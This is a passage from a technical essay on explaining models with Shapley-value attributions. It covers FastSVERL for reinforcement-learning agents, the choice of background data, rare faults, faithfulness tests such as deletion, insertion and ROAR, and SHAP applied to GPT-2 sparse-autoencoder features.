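FastSVERL, Beechey and Şimşek's faster version of SVERL, trains two networks. The first predicts action probabilities when some features are hidden, and the second, similar to FastSHAP's, outputs the attributions. Both learn from states the agent visited while following the policy, so FastSVERL doesn't need to run the policy on spliced states.

Explaining outcomes is harder because the expected return must be estimated separately for each pair of explained state and coalition. FastSVERL trains a single network to estimate all of these returns. The training data can come from stored experience or from new runs in which the agent sometimes acts on partial information. Such runs are harmless in a simulation, but few plant operators would allow them on real equipment.

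Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy of their estimates on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could compute exact Shapley values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour value function, the outcome value function and the outcome attributions. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate.

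The amount of training hardly changed in larger versions of the game, possibly because a good player reaches very few of the possible states. The behaviour value function needed about 1.1 million updates with 24 features and at least 43 million states, and about 1.2 million with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. These larger tests show only that training converged, because exact values could not be computed for comparison.

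Beechey and Şimşek also tried training without the first network. At each update, they instead drew one stored state that matched the explained state on the present features and used its action probability. This roughly halved the total training time and was as accurate as using the exact value function. Matching suits a board game with discrete features better than a plant with continuous sensor readings.

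When the policy is still changing, the explanations have to be updated along with it. Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent and its explanation networks together, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 explanation updates for each policy update. The attribution error rose sharply with 1 or 2 updates when the agent's play improved quickly, but stayed fairly low throughout with 10 or 50.

### Can old data stand in for new?

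If new runs are expensive, the analyst may have only a replay buffer, a store of the agent's experience during training. Earlier versions of the policy produced most of it, so its mix of states differs from that of the final policy. An exact correction would weight each state by its share under the final policy divided by its share in the buffer, but both shares are unknown. Beechey and Şimşek use the ratio of action probabilities instead:

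$$w_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid x_t)},$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that took action $a_t$ in state $x_t$.

This ratio corrects for the action taken in a state, but not for how often the agent reached that state. The training loss depends on the state and not on the logged action, so what matters is the average weight that each state receives. If the earlier policy could take every action, that average is

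$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_t(a \mid x)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) = 1.$$

In the old controller's log, for example, 10% of the full-tank rows record an open drain and get a weight of 9, while the other 90% get a weight of 1/9. These weights average 1, so full tanks still make up 50% of the weighted log, compared with 10% under the new controller. The correct weight for a full tank would be 0.2. Estimating such a weight from action probabilities generally means multiplying the ratios over all the steps that led to the state, and these products can vary enormously.

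In the small Mastermind game, the weights still gave a lower error than the unweighted buffer, but a higher one than data from the final policy. In the grid world, raw weights did worse than no weights, and they helped only after Beechey and Şimşek divided them by their sum within each training batch. It isn't clear where the improvement comes from, but one possibility is that some earlier policies never took certain actions that the final policy prefers, which would bring the average weight below 1 in states where the policies disagree.

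Even correct weights can't make up for states missing from the buffer. If the final policy runs a plant at a lower pressure than any earlier version did, the buffer has no rows at that pressure to weight. Beechey and Şimşek suggest collecting more experience near the end of training, when the policy is close to its final form.

### Comparing the possible backgrounds

The grid world also shows how each source of states affects an explanation. The next table gives explanations of the same move east by the same trained agent, all using the behaviour value function. The replay buffer in this example contains equal numbers of episodes from a random policy and from the trained agent.

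| Source of the states | Base value | Attribution to column | Attribution to row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample of the five cells below the goal row | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Log of a random policy | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Replay buffer | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Log of the trained agent | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Uniform sampling gives the cell at column 1, row 3 the same weight as any other, although the trained agent never goes there. The agent would move north from that cell, so being in column 1 no longer implies moving east, and SHAP gives the row as much credit as the column. A uniform sample is useful for testing how a policy responds across its permitted range, but in a system with more features, many sampled states may be physically impossible.

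A random policy visits only possible states, but it spends 69% of its time in the first row because it rarely makes progress. The replay buffer gives nearly the same result because random episodes last 34 steps on average and trained ones 3.5, so the random policy contributes 91% of the buffer's entries. In a task where mistakes end the episode early, later policies would contribute most of the entries.

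The best background for explaining normal operation is a closed-loop log of the deployed policy, recorded while the policy controls the system. The analyst has to replace this log after retraining the policy. Marginal draws from this log can still produce unrealistic queries. For example, if KernelSHAP keeps column 1 and draws the row from the trained agent's log, two sevenths of the queries land on the missing cell.

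Closed-loop logs can also make an important input look unimportant. A good pressure controller keeps the pressure nearly constant, so the pressure stays close to its background mean and receives small attributions. Suppose a linear controller's pressure input varies by ±0.3 in random states but only ±0.03 in operation. The average size of its attribution will be about ten times smaller on the closed-loop log, even though the controller responds identically to a given change in pressure. Removing the pressure sensor because of its small attributions would therefore be a mistake.

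#### A compressed-air controller

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained an agent in simulation to run the three air compressors of a tool factory. The agent's inputs were the air pressure, demand forecasts and each compressor's current output. On one representative day of factory data, the agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

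The SHAP analysis used 1,024 randomly sampled states as the background and explained another 120. Pressure ranked first in every setup, usually followed by the nearest forecast. The plotted pressures range over about ±0.3 on a normalised scale. If the trained agent keeps the pressure within a narrower band, sampling states from its own log could produce a different ranking.

The compressor levels received small attributions, perhaps partly because Bezold and colleagues summed each input's attributions across all three compressors' outputs. An input that raises one compressor's output by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2 gets a total of zero, even though it determines which compressor does the work.

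Bezold and colleagues also explained an agent after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the first compressor's level highest, above the pressure and the forecasts. They call this ranking an incorrect identification and conclude that attributions are informative only if the agent has learned a plausible policy. That doesn't follow, because a barely trained network may really respond most to that input. If it does, the explanation is faithful and gives an engineer a good reason not to deploy the agent.

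An analyst who wants to compare how two policies respond to the same inputs should use one background for both. When the aim is to explain what each policy does in operation, the background should come from that policy's own log, because the two may reach different states. For example, a barely trained controller would probably let the pressure drift into states that the trained one avoids.

### Readable imitations of a policy

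Another way to explain a policy is to train a simpler one to imitate it. Decision trees are the most common choice, with 17 examples in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression to imitate agents that had been trained with three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). They trained the imitations on the states that the agents visited during 1,000 episodes of each game, then let each imitation play. The table gives each imitation's return in LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, as a percentage of the original agent's.

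| Original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

Linear regression did badly partly because it predicts the action's code number and rounds it, which treats action 2 as halfway between actions 1 and 3. In RoadRunner, an Atari game with 18 actions, linear regression's return was close to zero, while the decision trees achieved 98.9% of the DQN agent's return and 102.7% of the PPO agent's.

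For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree chose the same action as the original agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression did so in 73.0%, yet logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's. When an imitation is in control, its own actions affect which states it reaches. If the tree's disagreements were spread evenly, there would be one every four or five steps, and each could take the lander to a state that the original agent never reached and the tree had no training data for.

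Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a replacement controller. For explaining the original agent, agreement on the states it visits is more relevant, and a return of 198.4% is a sign that the imitation behaves differently. Overall agreement can be high even when errors are concentrated in a few critical states, such as those just before landing.

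Two of the A2C agents never varied their action, one across all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman and the other across all 278,159 of RoadRunner. Every imitation that Qian and colleagues could fit matched these agents perfectly, and the SHAP attributions were negligible. Those attributions are faithful on the visited states, but they don't show that the networks would ignore their inputs in other states.

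### Rare but real states

Even rare faults are part of the operating distribution. Suppose the two-sensor system reads (1, 0) in 2% of cases because the second sensor has failed, and the two normal states split the other 98% equally. The output of 11 now occurs in operation, which raises the base value from 0.5 to 0.71. When the first sensor reads 1, the average output is 1.39, because those cases include the faults. The table gives the attributions, with the first sensor's listed first.

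| Log and value function | Normal state (1, 1) | Fault (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No faults, conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 5.75 and 4.75 |
| 2% faults, conditional | 0.34 and −0.05 | 5.63 and 4.66 |
| 2% faults, marginal | 2.94 and −2.65 | 5.39 and 4.90 |

When the log includes faults, the second sensor's conditional attribution at (1, 1) becomes slightly negative. A reading of 1 from that sensor rules out the fault, which lowers the expected output from 1.39 to 1. Marginal values still exaggerate the effect, because they combine a first reading of 1 with a second reading of 0 far more often than occurs in operation.

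If the log contains no faults, the conditional explanation of the normal state does not depend on the fault behaviour. Changing the extra 10 in the code to 1,000 would leave both attributions at 0.25. With 2% faults in the log, the same change would move the second sensor's attribution from −0.05 to about −29.

With the fault-free log as background, SHAP still gives reasonable attributions for the fault, 5.75 and 4.75, but only if someone thinks to explain that input and can run the model on it. An analyst who explains only logged states never sees the output of 11. FastSVERL's accuracy guarantee doesn't cover the fault either.

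A large log may still contain no faults. A set of 100 independent rows has a 13% chance of missing a fault that is present 2% of the time. Real faults tend to persist, so consecutive rows are far from independent. Bezold and colleagues recorded about two weeks of factory data at five-second intervals, or roughly 240,000 rows. A brief fault that occurs once a year has only about a 4% chance of appearing in a log of that length.

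Adding many copies of the fault to the background is a poor solution. If faults made up half the rows, the base value would rise from 0.71 to 5.75, and every explanation would compare the system with one that is broken half the time. Explaining the fault separately, with the normal state (1, 1) as the only background row, is better. The second sensor then receives +10 and the first receives zero, which accounts for the rise from 1 to 11. The calculation evaluates only (1, 1) and (1, 0), which both occur in operation.

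Engineers can construct inputs for faults that have never been logged. Bezold and colleagues tested their agent at fixed pressures of up to 8.3 bar, above the system's limit of 8 bar. Single inputs like these show the controller's immediate response. To see what happens next, engineers need to keep a simulation running after the fault, because the controller's response may lead to states that are also missing from the normal log.

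## How can one test whether an attribution is faithful?

Most tests of faithfulness change some features and check whether the model's output changes in line with the attributions. The changed inputs can be as unrealistic as the ones SHAP uses to query the model, in which case the test has the same problem it was meant to detect.

### Checks that prove little

Sarpong and Commey say that checking whether attributions add up to the required total is a trivial test for methods that guarantee it, such as KernelSHAP. An attribution's agreement with experts measures only its plausibility, and disagreement may just mean that the model is wrong.

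*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships between features and outcomes. This measures accuracy about the world rather than about the model. If debts cause defaults but a bank's model ignores debts, an explanation that correctly gives debts an attribution of zero would be unfaithful by this definition.

Other researchers test attributions by comparing them with those from a second explanation method. Sena and Azevedo report that their fast explainer's attributions match KernelSHAP's with an $R^2$ of 0.963. This shows that the explainer is a good replacement for KernelSHAP, but it also reproduces any distortion that unrealistic queries introduce into KernelSHAP's attributions.

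A randomisation check replaces the model's weights with random numbers and recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they can't reflect what the model learned. Passing the check is only weak evidence that KernelSHAP attributions are faithful, because they are computed from the model's outputs and would normally change whether the background data was good or bad.

### Deletion and insertion

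In a deletion test, the analyst replaces features with a neutral value, from highest attribution to lowest, and plots the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an input made entirely of neutral values and restores the features in the same order. The output should then rise quickly, so a large area is better.

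Consider the two-sensor model at (1, 1), with 0 as the neutral value. The marginal attributions of 3 and −2.5 rank the first sensor higher, so the insertion test goes from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), with outputs of 0, 11 and 1. The area under this curve is 5.75 on a horizontal axis from 0 to 1. The opposite order goes through (0, 1) and gives an area of 0.25. The conditional attributions are tied, so breaking the tie at random gives an average area of 3. The marginal attributions score much higher, but only because of the output of 11, which never occurs in operation. The deletion test favours them for the same reason.

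In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. They replaced pixels with noise, constant colours, local averages or altered versions of the image, and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

This problem arises even with a linear model. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, and Picard and colleagues prove that methods that rank features by this product then get the best deletion score. If the test adds random noise instead, the output changes by the weight times the noise, and methods that rank by weight alone do best. A deletion test therefore favours whichever method represents an absent feature the same way the test does. Chen and colleagues' LendingClub experiment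 replaced features with their means, which favoured marginal values in the same way.

The ranking from insertion tests was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Every existing replacement that Picard and colleagues tried had a trade-off between removing information and keeping the images typical. Their proposed method improved this trade-off by generating a replacement image that leaves the network's last internal layer inactive.

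*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports that SHAP's average insertion score on tabular data was lower than that of a random ranking. The test replaced features with random draws from a standard normal distribution, whereas SHAP normally fills in absent features from background rows. This mismatch may explain the low score.

These tests remain common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement because the scores are very sensitive to which replacement is used. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) cautions that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to drive the output for one particular sequence of altered images. Researchers have also begun to optimise attributions directly for these scores, which makes a high score weaker evidence of faithfulness.

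### Can a test stay on real inputs?

Another common score, infidelity, compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change. For an explained input $x$ and a random change $I$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The analyst chooses the distribution of $I$ and can allow only changes that lead to another real input. For the sensors, the only such change from (1, 1) is to (0, 0). The actual change in output is 1, but the marginal pair (3 and −2.5) and the conditional pair (0.25 and 0.25) both predict 0.5, so they have the same infidelity.

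A test that uses only the two operating states can check the sum of the attributions but not how SHAP divides that sum between the sensors. Testing the division requires changing one sensor's reading alone, so the result describes the model outside normal operation.

### Retraining after removal

A network may do badly on images with missing pixels because it has lost useful information or because it was not trained on such images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduces ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate these two causes. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new network's accuracy should drop sharply.

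Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these. Someone using a deletion test would have mistaken that part of the drop for the effect of lost information.

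Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks to test 18 methods at five levels of removal on three data sets, with five training runs for each combination.

Retraining also produces a different model, so ROAR no longer tests the original one. If the engineer removes the first sensor's reading and retrains, the new model uses the second sensor and loses no accuracy. ROAR would show no drop until both readings were removed, and nothing would cause the new model to contain the extra 10. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem with redundant features and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more features are removed.

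Their validation shows the difference between a feature carrying information about the answer and a model using that feature. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed high until they began removing the informative ones. They treat the original model's quick drop as an error caused by testing without retraining. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. The original model probably relied on the uninformative features, so an explanation that gave them credit could be faithful.

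*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies ROAR to KernelSHAP and points out that ROAR concerns the features' importance for accuracy, not for any specific prediction. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) summarises later work that also found problems with using a fixed replacement value and proposed alternatives.

### Data with known causes

Synthetic data can show which features matter in the data, but not which ones the model relies on, as in Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers that addresses this problem. Researchers insert a telltale word into the training data, verify that the trained model relies on it, and only then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. The verification step makes this a test of faithfulness to the model.

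Frye and colleagues checked conditional values on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's global conditional values.

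The agreement is expected because, if a model's predicted probability equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$, its conditional value function is $p(y \mid x_S)$, which is also what an ideal model trained only on the features in $S$ would predict. The check therefore supports interpreting conditional values as a measure of how well each feature predicts the answer, but the check is impractical with more than a few features.

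The same data allow a clear test of the value function. Because the data have only ten features, all binary, Frye and colleagues could average over matching rows directly, which gave the lowest achievable squared error, 0.0436. A network trained to predict the conditional averages had an error of 0.0441, and marginal draws had an error of 0.0634.

### Testing many models at once

Metamorphic testing checks software whose correct output is unknown by testing relationships that should hold between several outputs. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb applied it to SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026). They trained 85 models on each of two data sets, California Housing and Wine Quality, and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount for 50 test inputs.

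The table shows the share of cases in which SHAP violated each relationship. The second and third rows include only the model pairs to which those relationships apply.

| Expected relationship | California Housing | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 26% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 14% |
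| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 66% |
| Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes neither output nor explanation | 33% | 28% |
| The top two features' effects have the same ratio as their attributions | 51% | 70% |

Across all features, the rank correlation between attributions and effects was 0.626 for housing and 0.290 for wine, compared with about zero for random attributions. LIME's correlations were slightly higher, at 0.711 and 0.313.

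A violation doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a linear model has weights of 2 and 1, both features average zero in the background, and the explained input is (0.1, 1). The exact SHAP values are 0.2 and 1, so the second feature ranks first. Shifting each feature separately by 1 changes the output by 2 and 1, which violates the first relationship. The rankings differ because SHAP measures the effect of a feature's distance from the background, while the test shifts both features by the same amount. LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, which may explain its small advantage.

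Spieker and colleagues didn't vary the background data, so their study gives little evidence about its effect. They also note that shifted inputs may be unrealistic. This is a particular concern for the wine data because the eleven chemical measurements are correlated. The higher violation rate there could therefore come from the explanations, the test inputs or both.

### SHAP on the features of a language model

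A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict a film review's sentiment from these features. They then explained both with SHAP, using a fixed set of 100 training rows as the background.

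They then raised each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The sizes of the SHAP values and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the neural network. Both correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The correlations for direction were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was significant.

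Because SHAP was applied to the classifiers while the interventions changed GPT-2, even exact attributions for a classifier could disagree with the interventions' effects on GPT-2. The same problem can arise whenever a surrogate model is explained in place of the original.

The background may also explain much of the result for direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 held-out sentences. For the linear classifier, this average is

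$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\bigl(\bar{x}_j^{\text{held-out}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{background}}\bigr),$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight for feature $j$ and the bars denote means. Both sets of sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference between the means is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. A different 100 rows could reverse many of the signs. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects, so the test was able to detect direction. Attributions for individual sentences don't have this cancellation problem, and they did better on direction than the averages.

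In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 sentences in each of two conditions and checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activity had changed. They measured the probability that SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 by chance. It was 0.792 when they added a sentiment clause and 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The background could also contribute, because about 87% of feature values are zero. A feature that the deletion switches off therefore has the same value as in most background rows and can receive little credit.

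The study also shows why agreement between explanation methods is poor evidence of faithfulness. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, well above their correlations with the measured effects.

### Diagnostics for the background

To check whether the background is causing trouble, an analyst can start by saving the spliced inputs and scoring how typical they are, for instance by the distance from each one to the nearest logged row. The analyst can then compare these distances with those for real rows held out of the log. Picard and colleagues measured distance in the network's internal representation, which suits images better than comparing raw pixels.

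Unusual inputs matter only if the model responds to them differently, so the next step is to compare its outputs on spliced inputs with its outputs on inputs it receives in operation. Frye and colleagues did this with histograms. Plotting individual outputs is best, because an average over background rows can hide an extreme one. A classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so the analyst should compare whole distributions and not just ranges, ideally against outputs for real rows that match on the present features.

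The table applies these checks to the two-sensor model at (1, 1). In operation, the model outputs either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. The third and fourth columns cover the queries that keep exactly one sensor's reading.

| Background | Base value | Impossible inputs | Largest output | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operating states | 0.5 | 50% | 11 | 3 and −2.5 |
| (0, 0) only | 0 | 100% | 11 | 6 and −5 |
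| Columns shuffled separately | 3 | 50% | 11 | 1.75 and −3.75 |
| Column means | 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Both states, drawn conditionally | 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The base value reveals the problem with the shuffled columns, but only the typicality score detects the problem with the column means. For the plain model $x_1$, a background of both operating states would still produce impossible inputs 50% of the time, but the largest output would be 1 and there would be no sign of a hidden branch.

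An analyst can also repeat the explanation with several defensible backgrounds, such as last month's log and last year's. The analyst should draw a few random samples from each, because resampling alone changes the attributions. If the results for two backgrounds differ by more than this sampling noise, the explanation depends on the choice of background, and the analyst should report both results. They should not be averaged, because each background distribution defines its own target values, as Hwang and colleagues point out.

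The Jaccard distance is a simple measure of how much the sets of top features from different backgrounds disagree. It is 1 minus the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two top-three lists that share two features have a distance of 0.5. A distance of zero suggests that the top features are stable, but all the backgrounds may be producing the same kind of unrealistic input.

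### What should a report include?

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The right-hand column fills it in for the two-sensor model.

| Item to report | Two-sensor example |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Controller code; its numerical output at (1, 1) |
| Features and display | Two readings; signed attributions |
| Background | Both operating states, equally weighted |
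| Value function | Marginal |
| Coalitions | All four |
| Axioms | Efficiency and dummy hold; models that agree in operation can get different attributions |
| Approximation and uncertainty | Exact calculation |
| Sanity check | Removing the extra 10 changes the attributions to 0.5 and 0 |
| Faithfulness and stability | Insertion area of 5.75, obtained through (1, 0); no nearby real state for a stability test |
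| Known failure modes | Dependent features; impossible spliced inputs |

The checklist makes an explanation much easier to reproduce, but researchers can complete it without showing whether the background caused a problem. In Sarpong and Commey's illustration, a credit-risk model with 1,000 background rows, the entry for failure modes lists a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. It doesn't include the share of spliced records that are unrealistic, and the faithfulness score comes from adding random noise to the inputs, which can also make them unrealistic. It would help to add entries for the base value beside the mean output in operation, the share of atypical spliced inputs, and the model's range of outputs on them.
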